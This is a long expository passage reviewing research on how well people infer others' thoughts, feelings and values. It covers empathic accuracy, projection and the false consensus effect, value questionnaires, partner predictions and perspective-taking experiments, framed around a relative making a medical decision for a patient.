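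To find out which cues judges actually need, the researchers gave different groups different versions of the same clips. These are the results for the 72 judges who guessed both thoughts and feelings, the usual task:

| What the judges received | Average points, out of 32 | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Picture and sound | 9.06 | 28% |
| Sound only | 8.86 | 28% |
| Written transcript only | 6.12 | 19% |
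| Silent picture only | 4.15 | 13% |

Judges who could hear the target but not see them scored almost as well as judges who watched the full video. Judges who read only a transcript, without the tone of voice, scored about a third lower than those with the full video. Judges who watched the video without sound scored less than half as high.

The groups were small, with 14 people watching the silent film and 24 reading transcripts, and the difference between those two could be chance. But Gesn and Ickes had already found that judges did much worse when they watched a video whose soundtrack had been filtered to make the words unintelligible. Hodges and Kezer point out that working from a transcript is mentally harder than listening, so the transcript scores may understate how much the words convey.

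Judges shift their attention depending on the question. When Hall and Schmid Mast asked only about feelings, scores for silent film rose to 5.38 points, though chance could explain a rise of that size. Judges still did better with sound.

The procedure may exaggerate the importance of words. Targets hear themselves talking on the film just before they report their thoughts, so some may infer those thoughts from what they said instead of remembering them. A judge who made the same inference from the same words would then be scored as accurate. Hall and Schmid Mast told targets to report only what they distinctly remembered, and they think this bias is unlikely but can't rule it out.

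Hodges and Kezer found that judges whose guesses stayed closer to what the target was saying aloud were more accurate. This was true even when the target's thoughts had little to do with his words, though the benefit was smaller. One man, for example, was thinking about a recent idea of his while saying that he didn't like to describe himself. In these tests, speech is the most useful kind of behavior for working out what someone is thinking.

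### How stereotypes can help

Judges also bring expectations with them. Lewis and colleagues had raters score how typical of a new mother each woman's thoughts were, and how typical each student's guesses were. One woman's thought about how exhausting a newborn is, and how hard it was to find time for herself, rated as very typical. Another woman's sadness that her old self was lost rated as much less so. The researchers' statistical model gives these average scores, where "typical" and "unusual" mean one standard deviation above and below the mean:

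| | Typical guess | Unusual guess |
|---|---|---|
| Typical thought | 35% | 18% |
| Unusual thought | 25% | 21% |

Students were most accurate when they guessed what a new mother would usually think. When such a stereotype is true, it works like a population baseline. Stereotyped guesses had the largest advantage when the woman was thinking something typical, but they were slightly more accurate than other guesses even when she wasn't.

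Hodges and Kezer expected the opposite result for Middle Eastern men, because they thought Americans' stereotypes of these men would be hostile and wrong. But stereotyped guesses were more accurate here too. When the researchers asked 60 other students to describe the stereotypes, the answers were milder than they had expected. Some were negative, such as that these men come from war-torn countries, but others were that they are hard-working or like spicy food. The students may also have known of harsher stereotypes that they didn't report.

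Neither research team told some judges to use stereotypes and others to avoid them, so a student might have made a typical guess simply because the woman had just said something typical. Lewis and colleagues adjusted for how easy each thought was to infer from the film, and the pattern remained, which makes this explanation less likely.

A false stereotype can make judges worse. Ickes told Bye about a study in which married men, ranging from kind husbands to physically abusive ones, watched films of women describing their marital problems to a therapist. The abusive men tended to believe that women constantly think critical and rejecting things about men. When a woman became distraught, the non-abusive men reported sympathy, and the more sympathy they felt, the more accurately they read her. The abusive men reported contempt and were much less accurate.

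### When people would rather not know

People sometimes have a reason to misread what someone else is thinking. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People's Minds* (Hodges, Kezer and colleagues, 2024) discusses an experiment by Simpson, Ickes and Blackstone in which dating partners talked about how attractive they found other people. Participants whose relationships this threatened were less accurate about what their partners were thinking.

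Ickes and Simpson call this motivated inaccuracy, meaning that people avoid reading thoughts that would hurt them or their relationship. Hodges and colleagues add that the results don't show whether the mistakes were comforting, such as underestimating a partner's interest in someone else. If the mistakes weren't comforting, a simpler explanation would be that upset people find it hard to concentrate.

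People can benefit from not knowing what someone else is thinking. Simpson, Oriña and Ickes (2003), in *When Accuracy Hurts, and When It Helps*, filmed married couples trying to resolve a problem. Spouses who read their partner's thoughts more accurately felt less close afterwards if those thoughts threatened the relationship, but closer if the thoughts were harmless. A daughter who dreads losing her father might similarly have reason not to notice signs that he would refuse a ventilator, although these experiments did not test anything like her situation.

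People can also be motivated to be more accurate. In earlier work, Hinnekens and colleagues found that partners who pushed for change during an argument tended, on some measures, to read the other person better. Ickes says that women often try harder at the task because others expect them to be empathic, and that men did just as well as women when he paid them for accuracy. But Hodges and colleagues conclude that stronger motivation improved accuracy in some studies and reduced it in others.

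### Confidence and skill

People are poor judges of how accurately they read others. The psychologist Nicholas Epley told the University of Chicago Magazine that married couples in his experiments predicted each other's thoughts slightly better than chance, but believed they did much better. Zaki et al. (2008) also note that people's questionnaire ratings of how strongly they share others' feelings have not consistently predicted how accurately they read those feelings.

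One reason may be that there is little general skill for people to know about. In the study of new mothers, differences between judges accounted for only 7% of the variation in accuracy, while differences between thoughts accounted for 19%. There was no sign that some women were easier to read than others overall. Most of the remaining variation was unexplained. Hodges and Kezer found a somewhat larger but still small share for judges, about 11%.

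Accuracy may depend more on the conversation than on the person. Pradhan et al. tested 50 pairs of people who were already close and 52 pairs of strangers. When one member of a pair read the other accurately, the other tended to be accurate too. But people's accuracy in these conversations was unrelated to their accuracy on a test without interaction. Someone who has had several good conversations could easily conclude that they are perceptive, when their accuracy came from the conversations and the other people were reading them well too.

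Even tests with the same name can measure different abilities. In another version of the empathic accuracy test, judges watch a film and continuously turn a dial to show how positive or negative the target feels. Hodges and colleagues know of one study in which people took both this test and Ickes's, and their scores were uncorrelated. Someone who can tell when a friend's mood drops may not know what the friend is upset about.

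### From passing thoughts to lasting values

Ickes told Bye that scores seem to have an upper limit of around 60%. He suspects that evolution kept people from becoming perfect mind readers, since someone fully aware of everyone's needs might neglect their own children, but he says he doesn't know how anyone would test this. The limit may simply reflect measurement error. Targets forget thoughts, leave out embarrassing ones and describe others vaguely, and raters disagree about what counts as similar, so even a judge who knew exactly what the target had been thinking would lose points.

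It is hard to estimate a ceiling on accuracy for these tests. The ceilings worked out earlier depend on asking people the same question twice, but a passing thought happens only once. If a researcher asked about the same moment again a week later, the target might just repeat what she remembered writing.

The films are also short, and many of the judges are college students watching strangers. A relative has had years to notice what someone keeps coming back to. Those years probably help more with judging values than with judging thoughts, because values show over many choices, while a thought may last only seconds. A woman might correctly guess that her partner is irritated about a bill without knowing whether he cares more about security or pleasure. The daughter might know that her father prizes his independence but have no idea what he is thinking as he looks out of the window.

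## Ratings of a person's values by people who know them

A researcher can check whether the daughter is right about her father's independence by giving them both the same questionnaire about him and comparing their answers. Many such studies use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of values. He arranges ten basic values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. For example, someone who craves adventure will find it hard to put safety first.

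| Broad group | Basic values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (freedom, independence), stimulation | Conservation |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |
| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement | Self-transcendence |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (loyalty, helpfulness), universalism (equality, care for nature) | Self-enhancement |

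The tenth value, hedonism, falls between openness to change and self-enhancement. Hanel, Wolfradt and colleagues (2018) note in *The Perception of Family, City, and Country Values is often Biased* that findings from more than 70 countries support this arrangement.

The questionnaire consists of short portraits of imaginary people. One portrait, quoted in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, is "It is important to her to care for nature." The target marks how similar she is to this person, from 1 (not at all like me) to 6 (very much like me). An acquaintance reads the same portraits and marks how similar each one is to the target. Strangers, and more recently language models, can rate the target in the same way.

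Researchers usually take one value at a time and correlate targets' ratings of themselves with their acquaintances' ratings of them across all the pairs. Knowing that most people care more about kindness than power therefore doesn't raise the correlation. Some researchers also subtract each person's average rating from all their ratings, so that a habit of rating everything high doesn't affect it either. Projection can still inflate the scores.

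### How well acquaintances do

In *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five*, Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues (2014) asked whether values are too subjective for other people to judge. Across Schwartz's four broad groups of values, the median correlation between people's ratings of themselves and ratings by others who knew them well was 0.47. For the Big Five personality traits, it was 0.51. The raters therefore judged values about as well as traits, even though values are beliefs about what matters, while traits describe how someone behaves.

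Dobewall and colleagues call this accuracy "remarkable". To get a sense of its size, imagine picking two targets at random and asking which of them cares more about tradition. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.47 means that the acquaintances' ratings put the two in the right order about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. (The simpler conversion given earlier, (1 + r) / 2, is for questions with only two answers.)

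After a correction for measurement error, the median correlations rose above 0.65. The correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two questionnaires' reliabilities:

corrected r = r / √(reliability of target's answers × reliability of judge's answers)

In a Polish study described below, for example, the correlation for hedonism was 0.53, and the reliabilities were 0.65 for targets and 0.71 for judges. Dividing 0.53 by the square root of 0.65 × 0.71, which is 0.68, gives 0.78. This estimates what the correlation would be if neither questionnaire had any noise.

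The corrected figure helps show whether people have some idea of each other's values, but it overstates how accurate they are in practice. Correcting for noise in the father's answers is fair, since no judge could predict it, but noise in his daughter's own answers should count against her accuracy because the hospital has to act on the answer she actually gives. Correcting only for the targets' noise would raise the hedonism figure to 0.66.

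The correction can also be too large. These studies often measure reliability by how closely a person's answers to different questions about the same value agree. Two questions about humility may agree poorly because they ask about different sides of it, but the formula counts all of that disagreement as noise. In the Polish study, the correction raised the correlation for humility from 0.27 to 0.56.

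### Which values show

That study, Skimina and Cieciuch (2018), *Value structure and priorities*, divided Schwartz's circle into 19 narrower values. The 422 participants came in pairs who knew each other well, mostly friends, spouses and romantic partners. Each person filled in the questionnaire about themselves and then about their partner. These are the three values on which they agreed most, the four on which they agreed least, and the one closest to the father's independence:

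| Value | Correlation | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Tradition | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Wealth | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Independence of action | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Tolerance | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| A safe and stable society | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Being dependable | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Public image | 0.17 | 0.35 |

The average uncorrected correlation for the 19 values was 0.35. Correlations for the broad groups of values were higher, at 0.44 to 0.56, partly because a score based on more questions contains less noise. The correlation for independence of action was 0.31, which means that friends and partners would correctly say which of two people values it more about 60% of the time. This figure may be slightly high, because people chose who took part with them and probably chose someone who knew them well.

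Hedonism and wealth may be easy to judge because they show in how people spend their weekends and their money. Dependability may be hard to judge because nearly everyone claims it. It ranked third of the 19 values in people's descriptions of themselves, so friends may have only small differences to notice.

But people are not very good at telling which values they can judge accurately. Skimina and Cieciuch summarize a 2016 study by McDonald and Letzring in which participants rated values as more visible than personality traits but judged individual traits more accurately. Participants thought achievement was one of the most visible values, yet agreement about it was not especially high in that study or in Poland, where the correlation was 0.38. Skimina and Cieciuch suggest that friends may judge a person's ambition better than the person does, in which case the low agreement would be partly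 the person's own mistake. They propose checking whose ratings better predict what the person achieves.

People also overestimate how much they learn, or give away, when someone talks about values. In *Value revelations* (2008), people who stated their values thought this revealed more about them than observers thought it did. *Information quality in personality judgment* describes an experiment with 344 students who didn't know each other. Some told their group three things that were very important to them, and others gave three facts that set them apart. The students believed they learned more about someone's personality from the values than from the facts, but hearing the values gave no clear overall advantage in judging it. A father who has told his daughter that he values his independence may overestimate how well she now knows what he wants.

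### Seeing one's own values in other people

Where judges don't know what a person values, they may also assume that the person shares their own values. Ginosar Yaari, Katsoty and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Wishful Perceiving*, which combines six studies of 2,225 people in Israel, Italy, Poland and Finland. Participants reported their own values and the values, behavior or traits of someone close to them, and that person answered the same questions.

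A daughter who values tradition and thinks her father does too might be projecting, or he might have raised her to value it. The researchers separated these explanations by statistically controlling for the rated person's own answer. For example, two fathers might give the same answers about tradition, while only one has a daughter who cares a great deal about it. If she rates her father as more traditional than the other daughter rates hers, the fathers' answers can't explain the difference.

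Ginosar Yaari and colleagues found this pattern for both values and behavior, in judgments of spouses, romantic partners, parents, children and friends. They also found some evidence that it was stronger in better relationships. This is awkward for hospitals, which would naturally prefer to ask the relative closest to the patient.

The Polish data give some idea of how large the bias is. Skimina and Cieciuch found that judges' ratings of their partners were about as similar to the judges' own values as the partners really were. They took this to mean that the judges were simply noticing real similarities. But a judge who noticed only real similarities, with the limited accuracy these judges had, would show less assumed similarity than that. The expected figure is the real similarity multiplied by the self-other correlation:

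| Broad group | Real similarity | Self-other correlation | Expected assumed similarity | Observed assumed similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Conservation | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Self-transcendence | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Self-enhancement | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

The observed figure is higher than expected in all four rows. Noise in the targets' answers might hide some real similarity, but allowing for it raises the expected figures only to between 0.07 and 0.12. These judges therefore seem to have projected, but not much. When the same correlations are used to predict a judge's rating from both people's values, the target's values get about four to nine times as much weight as the judge's own.

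Some of this bias may come from the procedure, since the judges had described themselves just before describing their partners. In *On being better than average in values*, Elster, Bardi and colleagues (2026) asked Americans about their own values and those of "most others". The two sets of answers correlated at 0.45 on average when people gave both in one sitting, but at 0.29 in a second group that gave them ten weeks apart. The groups came from different survey panels, so the gap in time may not explain all of the difference.

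People can also adopt values they believe someone else holds. A daughter who mistakenly believes that her father values hard work may come to value it herself to be like him. In the data, this would look the same as projecting her own love of hard work onto him.

Stattin and Kim (2018) found lower accuracy than Dobewall and colleagues did. For *Both parents and adolescents project their own values*, they asked 518 pairs of parents and adolescents to rate how important humanistic, environmental and achievement values were to themselves and to each other. Both parents and adolescents projected their own values substantially and judged each other's with low accuracy. Perhaps parents and teenagers know less about each other's values than friends and spouses do, but the studies also used different questions and statistical models. An adult daughter's accuracy could be closer to either result.

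*Similarity and assumed similarity in personality reports of well-acquainted persons* (2009), an earlier study of personality, may help explain where people project. Lee, Ashton and colleagues found that people assumed those they knew well were like them mainly in honesty-humility, which includes fairness and lack of greed, and in openness to experience, the traits most closely tied to values. The researchers also measured values directly, and Skimina and Cieciuch report that self-other agreement averaged 0.29 for the ten basic values.

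Later work partly supports this account. *Assumed similarity in personality within intimate relationships* studied couples in Denmark and China and found more assumed similarity in honesty-humility than in traits such as extraversion. *Seeing me seeing you* (2020) linked assumed similarity to personal values even among strangers, so wanting to feel close to a loved one can't be the whole explanation. The Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Do We Really Know Our Loved Ones?* (2025) mentions two explanations. People may assume that others share their values because this is easier than working out what others value, or because they want to think well of those close to them, whose values reflect on their own identity.

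*Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character* reports that people projected their own moral character onto others they knew well, but still judged those others' character reasonably accurately, even after the researchers controlled for similarity.

### What people think everyone else values

People make a different mistake when judging the values of society at large. Hanel and colleagues surveyed 1,184 residents of Greater Manchester about their own values and those of a typical person living there. The sample was representative, so the residents' guesses about a typical person can be checked against the average of their own answers.

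| Value | Average own answer (rank of 10) | Average guess for a typical resident (rank of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.66 (1st) | 4.03 (3rd) |
| Universalism | 4.51 (2nd) | 3.59 (7th) |
| Hedonism | 3.64 (7th) | 4.27 (1st) |
| Power | 2.82 (10th) | 3.58 (8th) |

Residents thought their neighbors valued pleasure most, but the neighbors themselves ranked it seventh. The rank correlation between the real and guessed orders of all ten values was only 0.27. In the Polish study, where people described someone they knew, the two orders correlated at 0.95. Someone who knows little about a particular person can do well by guessing the average answer, but these results suggest that people may not know what the average answer is.

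People who had lived in a foreign country made similar mistakes. Hanel and colleagues asked 24 Brazilian students who had stayed in the United States how much Americans valued power, prestige and success. The students' guesses averaged 6.40 on a seven-point scale, while a representative sample of Americans averaged 4.20.

The pattern also appears outside the West. Elster and colleagues surveyed 993 adults in the United States, China and Malaysia, and in all three countries people rated power as more important to most others than to themselves. But Malaysians, unlike Americans, thought others valued benevolence as much as they themselves did.

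Some of the gap may come from people describing themselves too favorably. The Polish participants' friends and partners also rated them as caring slightly more about power and success, and slightly less about other people's welfare, than the participants said they did. But those differences were less than 0.2 points on a six-point scale, compared with 0.92 for universalism in Manchester, so self-flattery alone probably can't explain the Manchester gap.

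Hanel and colleagues' evidence about families is weaker. They asked 210 German students to rate how important each value was to themselves, their family and their country. The average ratings for power were 2.94 for themselves, 2.93 for their family and 4.94 for their country. Students who gave higher ratings for themselves also tended to give higher ratings for their families. But nobody asked the families to rate their own values, so the students may have been projecting or may have been right.

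People both project their own values onto others and think others are worse than themselves, and these two tendencies are compatible. In Manchester, people who cared more about power also thought their neighbors cared more about it, but nearly everyone's guess could still be too high. For example, a resident who rates power at 2 for herself might guess 3.3 for her neighbors, while one who rates it at 4 for himself might guess 3.9. The second guess is higher because that resident cares more about power, but both guesses are well above the true average of 2.82.

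### From values to a choice

These studies mostly score one value at a time, but many choices involve conflicts between values. Elster and colleagues point out that behavior probably depends on which value a person puts first, rather than on how highly they rate any one value.

Suppose the father rates independence at 6 and being there for his family at 5, while most men his age rate both at 4. His daughter guesses 5 and 6. Each guess is only one point off, and she is right that both matter more to him than to most men his age, so her answers would help raise both correlations. But she has the order wrong, so if he could live to see his grandchildren grow up only by depending on a machine, she might choose the opposite of what he would.

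Even people who rank someone's values in the right order might not be able to predict what that person will do. *Values psychological perspectives* (2015) observes that people feel they can predict someone's behavior when they know that person's values, although the situation limits how much values affect behavior.

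## Experiments on projection and perspective taking

Questionnaires show that people tend to see their own values in those close to them, but not how this happens or whether people would judge others' values more accurately if they stopped doing this. Psychologists have studied both questions by having people make a choice and guess what others would choose, or by telling them how to guess.

### The sandwich-board experiment

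In the 1970s, an experimenter at Stanford asked 80 students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". They would get course credit even if they refused. Each student decided privately, then estimated how many of their peers would agree. Forty-eight students agreed and 32 refused (Ross, Greene and House, 1977, *The "False Consensus Effect"*). Those who agreed thought that 62% of their peers would too, while those who refused thought that only 33% would agree.

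The false consensus effect is this gap between the two groups' estimates. People can show it without thinking that most others are like them. Someone who walks a tightrope between skyscrapers knows that few people would join him, but he probably finds it less strange than the rest of us do. People who show the effect can also be right. The students who agreed to wear the board estimated almost exactly right, since 60% of all the students agreed.

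The effect appears in small matters too. Ross and colleagues asked another 80 students to describe themselves on 34 points and estimate how many college students were the same. On 32 of the points, students who fit a description thought it was more common than other students did. For example, students who preferred brown bread to white thought 52.5% of students shared their taste, while those who preferred white thought only 37.4% preferred brown.

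People also draw stronger conclusions about others from choices they wouldn't make themselves. Students who refused to wear the sandwich board thought that agreeing revealed more about someone's personality than refusing did, but students who wore it saw little difference.

Part of the false consensus effect may come from people imagining different things when they answer the same question. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* describes an experiment in which people answered either a general or a specific version of a question. The effect was larger for the general version, which left more room for interpretation. For example, one student asked to wear a sandwich board may picture friends laughing along, while another pictures strangers jeering. Each may be right about how most people would respond to the scene they imagine.

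Nicholas Epley and colleagues proposed a more general explanation in 2004, in which people start from their own view and adjust it for ways the other person differs, but usually stop too soon. Adjusting takes effort, and *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) cites research in which people relied more on their own view when they had less time, attention or motivation.

### When one's own view is good evidence

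A person's own choice is evidence about other people because it is a sample of one from the population, so projection is not necessarily a mistake.

Suppose a student has no idea how many of her peers would wear the board, and considers every percentage from 0 to 100 equally likely. She then notices that she would wear it herself. Under these assumptions, if she has seen y people agree out of n, her best estimate of the share who would agree is

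(y + 1) / (n + 2).

Her own choice makes both y and n equal to 1, so she should estimate 2/3, or 67%. A student who would refuse should estimate 1/3, or 33%. The students actually estimated 62% and 33%, so they reasoned roughly as they should have if they knew nothing about anyone but themselves.

But they surely knew more than that. If the student had seen 12 of 20 others agree, she should estimate 61% agreement if she would agree herself and 57% if she wouldn't. Her own choice should then shift her estimate by only about 4 points, rather than 33. The false consensus effect is a mistake to the extent that people give their own choice more weight than they would give a stranger's.

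Some people would badly misjudge what their peers believe even if they reasoned perfectly. In a sample described by the psychologist Pelham, 30% of college students believed that aliens with technology exist, and these believers thought that about 60% of their peers agreed. A believer who knew nothing about other students should have guessed even higher. Pelham adds that people seem to project their own beliefs onto others even when they have been taught about the effect or are paid well for accuracy.

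Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, worked out how much people should project their own attitudes onto others. Participants predicted the attitudes of the average married American consumer, their average fellow graduate student, or their own spouse. One statement on the questionnaire was "I would like to spend a year in London or Paris". Hoch then calculated how much weight each participant should have given their own answers, considering what else they knew about the target.

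He found that 65% of participants would have been more accurate if they had relied more on their own views. Among those predicting the average consumer, 63% projected too much, compared with 16% of those predicting fellow students and 24% of those predicting a spouse. People had trouble finding other useful information and applying it consistently, so their own attitudes were often their best guide. Eyal and colleagues note that the married participants would have predicted their spouses better if they had given their own answers to every question.

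A hypothetical example shows why the right amount of projection depends on the couple. Ruth and Sam each predict their spouse's answers to a set of yes-or-no questions. Ruth agrees with her husband on 80% of the questions and Sam agrees with his wife on 40%, so those are the shares they would get right by giving their own answers. When they set their own views aside and use what else they know, each of them is right 60% of the time.

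| How often the judge gives their own answer | Ruth's score | Sam's score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% | 60% |
| On a random half of the questions | 70% | 50% |
| Always | 80% | 40% |

Projection helps Ruth and hurts Sam by the same amount. But Ruth doesn't understand her husband any better when she scores 80% than when she scores 60%. To score above 80%, she would have to know which questions they disagree about.

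Researchers have found the same mixture of bias and accuracy in real couples. Kenny and Acitelli (2001), in *Accuracy and bias in the perception of the partner*, studied 238 dating and married couples and concluded that bias can sometimes lead to accuracy. *Accuracy and Bias in Perceptions of Spouses' Life‐Sustaining Medical Treatment Preferences* reported that husbands and wives of kidney patients also relied heavily on their own preferences when predicting which life-sustaining treatments the patients would want, and that this made their predictions modestly accurate.

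### Couples predicting food, films and kitchens

In *Older but not wiser*, Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd (2010) tested whether couples learn each other's tastes over time. They recruited 38 younger couples, together for about two years on average, and 20 older couples, together for about 41. Each person rated 40 dishes, 40 films and 38 kitchen designs on a four-point scale, then predicted their partner's ratings. Most items were unfamiliar, so that people couldn't just remember what their partner had said about them.

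| | Younger couples | Older couples |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions exactly right | 42.2% | 36.5% |
| Score if judges had always given their own answer | 34.6% | 34.3% |
| Score for always giving the age group's most popular answer | 40.6% | 44.1% |
| What judges thought they had scored | 61.6% | 62.0% |

Blind guessing would score 25%. The older couples beat that, but did worse than a stranger would have done by always giving the most popular answer for their age group. The younger couples did only slightly better than this population baseline. The comparison is a little unfair to the couples, because the researchers took the most popular answers from the same ratings they used to score the baseline. Real judges would have had to guess which answers were popular. When the researchers asked people about a typical person of their partner's age and sex, younger people named the most popular answer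 for only 33% of the items and older people for 44%.

Projecting completely would have made these couples' predictions less accurate, though it would have helped Hoch's married participants. Partners gave identical ratings on 34.5% of the items, only slightly more than the 30.5% for people paired with someone else of the opposite sex in their age group. Spouses may resemble each other more in general attitudes than in tastes for obscure films and kitchen cabinets.

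The older couples did worse mainly because they more often projected their own ratings onto partners who disagreed with them. On those items, older judges gave their own rating as their prediction 48% of the time, compared with 37% for younger judges. The two age groups were about equally accurate on items where the partners agreed.

When people rated the same items again six to eight weeks later, they gave the same rating only 53% of the time. A calculation like the one used earlier for two-way questions suggests that even a judge who knew them perfectly would have scored between 53% and 71%. The couples thought they had scored about 62%, which would have been close to the best possible score.

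A much larger study contradicts the finding about age. Scheibehenne, Mata and Richter (2018), in *Accuracy of Food Preference Predictions in Couples*, analyzed 2,854 people from a representative survey of German households. Each person rated six common foods, such as honey, peanuts or tofu sausage, on a seven-point scale and predicted their partner's ratings. Predictions were off by about one point on average. Couples who had been together thirty years longer were slightly more accurate, by about 0.15 points.

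The researchers suggest that the results differ because the earlier study was small and unrepresentative, because it used unusual dishes rather than everyday foods, and because people in new relationships may be especially attentive. The larger study is better evidence about couples in general, but neither study followed the same couples over time. Decades together probably make little difference to this kind of accuracy. The researchers also cite a review of 27 studies that found no correlation between accuracy and relationship length.

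### Confidence grows faster than accuracy

Time together makes people more confident in their judgments of each other. Swann and Gill (1997), in *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception*, studied 57 couples who had been dating for about a year and a half on average. One member of each couple answered questions about their sexual history, their opinion of themselves and how much they enjoyed various activities. The other predicted the answers. For the 37 activities, the predicting partners thought they had gotten an average of 21.8 answers exactly right, but they had gotten only 10.8.

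People who were more involved in the relationship were more confident on all four questionnaires, and those who had been together longer were more confident about their partner's sexual history. Neither involvement nor time together predicted how closely people's answers followed the pattern of their partner's answers. On a second measure, which compared couples with one another, more involved people were more accurate about activities but not clearly so about anything else.

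Couples who don't feel they know each other may break up early, which would leave only confident people in the longer relationships. Swann and Gill therefore also followed 40 college roommates who had started out as strangers. Over six weeks, their average confidence rose from 63% to 70%. The average correlation between predicted and actual answers rose from about 0.42 to 0.47. That increase could easily be chance, but the study was too small to rule out a real improvement of that size.

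Swann and Gill think that people become confident because they form a rich picture of someone, whether or not the details are relevant. For example, a woman may know that her boyfriend gives to charity and goes to church every week. These facts fit together into a picture of a moral person, and may make her more certain that he has had few sexual partners, even if they are unrelated to how many he has had. In a third study, people in longer and more involved relationships had richer impressions of their partners, and those with richer impressions were more confident.

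Eyal and colleagues' data allow a direct comparison between partners and strangers. In one of their experiments, people predicted how much someone would agree with 21 statements, on a seven-point scale. Some predicted their romantic partner's answers, and others predicted those of a stranger after a short conversation. These are the results for people who received no advice on how to do it:

| Target | Exactly right, out of 21 | Judges' own estimate |
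|---|---|---|
| Romantic partner | 4.6 | 13.4 |
| Stranger | 3.4 | 8.3 |

People predicted about one more answer correctly for a partner than for a stranger, but thought they had predicted five more. Random guessing would get 3 answers right.

### Imagining oneself in another's place

An obvious remedy for projection is to try to see things from the other person's point of view. Eyal and colleagues described some of their experiments to 336 people online and asked which group would be more accurate, one that took the other person's perspective or one that received no special instructions. About 68% chose the first group, 16% chose the second, and the rest expected no difference.

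The researchers expected perspective taking to help too, and they kept designing new experiments because it didn't, eventually running 25. In the first 15, people looked at pictures or videos of strangers and tried to identify emotions from faces, eyes or posture, tell real smiles from fake ones, or detect lies. In the next nine, people either predicted what a partner or a new acquaintance would think of activities, films, jokes, videos, works of art or statements of opinion, or played the two sides of a performance review and guessed each other's impressions.

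In each experiment, the researchers told some people to imagine being the other person. In the tests with strangers, these people said they tried harder to take the other person's perspective, and they took longer to answer, but they generally weren't more accurate. In the first experiment, they identified 17.9 of 24 emotions correctly, compared with 19.1 for people without the instruction. In one test of fake smiles, they did worse than people without the instruction, but in a repeat they did better.

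Across all 25 experiments, perspective takers scored 0.23 standard deviations lower on average, a small difference. If one person were picked at random from each group, the perspective taker would have the lower score about 56% of the time. The researchers tested several explanations but still don't know why perspective taking lowered scores. For example, scores didn't fall when people were told to think hard, or rise when they were told to trust their intuition.

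Everyone in the experiments was already trying to work out what someone else thought or felt, and the instruction changed only how they went about it. The results therefore don't show that thinking about other people is useless. Eyal and colleagues suggest that in ordinary life, perspective taking might remind a politician to consider what voters want before proposing a policy. They also cite evidence that it makes people more empathetic and more willing to cooperate.

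### Less bias without more accuracy

Earlier researchers had found that perspective taking makes people rely less on their own point of view. Eyal and colleagues found this too, most clearly in a puzzle about a girl named Vicki. She puts her violin in a blue box and leaves the room, and her sister moves it to a red one. People who know that the violin is in the red box tend to overestimate the chance that Vicki will look there first. Participants who imagined being Vicki made this mistake less.

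In that puzzle, reducing the bias has to improve accuracy, because the researchers made the judge's own knowledge misleading. Many earlier experiments had the same feature. If researchers ask Democrats and Republicans only about issues on which the parties disagree, anyone who projects less will be more accurate, even without learning anything about the other side. A fairer test would also include issues on which the parties agree, and would check whether people can tell the two kinds of issue apart.

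In one of the experiments with couples, people who imagined being their partner projected their own opinions less, but their predictions weren't consistently more accurate. The correlation between their own opinions and the ones they predicted for their partner was 0.37, compared with 0.57 among people who received no instructions. The correlation between predicted and actual opinions was almost the same in both groups, at 0.46 and 0.48 respectively. The perspective takers got about one more answer exactly right out of 21, but in a repeat of the experiment they did slightly worse than the others.

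In several experiments, the researchers told another group of participants to assume that the target saw everything as they did. These participants projected much more, but their predictions were not significantly less accurate.

In the hypothetical example, Ruth can stop giving her own answers and still have nothing better to replace them with. Similarly, if the daughter at the bedside sets aside her own horror of ventilators, she removes one source of error, but she still has to know something about how her father felt.

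### Asking, and seeing what the other person saw

Eyal and colleagues' last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner directly. They recruited 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner in each couple predicted how strongly the other would agree or disagree with 20 statements, many of them from Hoch's research. Some predicting partners first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

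| What the judge did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | Judges' own estimate | Correlation with partner's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 4.9 | 12.6 | 0.50 |
| Imagined being their partner | 4.0 | 13.5 | 0.39 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 | 0.65 and 0.66 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 | 0.81 |

Judges who asked about everything got far more answers right than judges who received no advice. Judges who imagined being their partner got about one fewer right than the no-advice group, a difference that could be due to chance. Their predictions were also off by more on average (1.7 points versus 1.5), and that difference is less likely to be due to chance.

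Even the judges who asked about everything were exactly right less than half the time. They had heard their partner's opinions in words and had to convert them to a seven-point scale, so a partner who said she "mostly" agreed could have meant either of two numbers. The correlation of 0.81 is a better measure of how much they had learned.

Judges did better on the test after hearing the answers, but surprisingly, they didn't realize how much the answers had helped. On a scale from 0 to 10, judges who had asked about every statement rated their confidence at 7.6 on average, and those who had received no advice rated theirs at 7.3. The difference could easily be chance.

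Asking about half the statements improved predictions only for that half. Hoch's items were meant to be unrelated, so answers to closely related questions would probably help a judge more. But a couple who have talked at length about money and politics may still know little about each other's views on illness.

People can also learn about someone's reactions by putting themselves in the same situation rather than just imagining it. *Inferring Perspective Versus Getting Perspective* (Zhou, Majka and Epley, 2017) reports five experiments in which people predicted how a stranger felt while looking at 50 emotionally evocative pictures. They could either watch the stranger's face or look at the pictures themselves. Those who saw the pictures were much more accurate, but people overestimated how well they could do by watching faces. They also overestimated how much faces reveal and how much people's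 reactions to the same picture differ.

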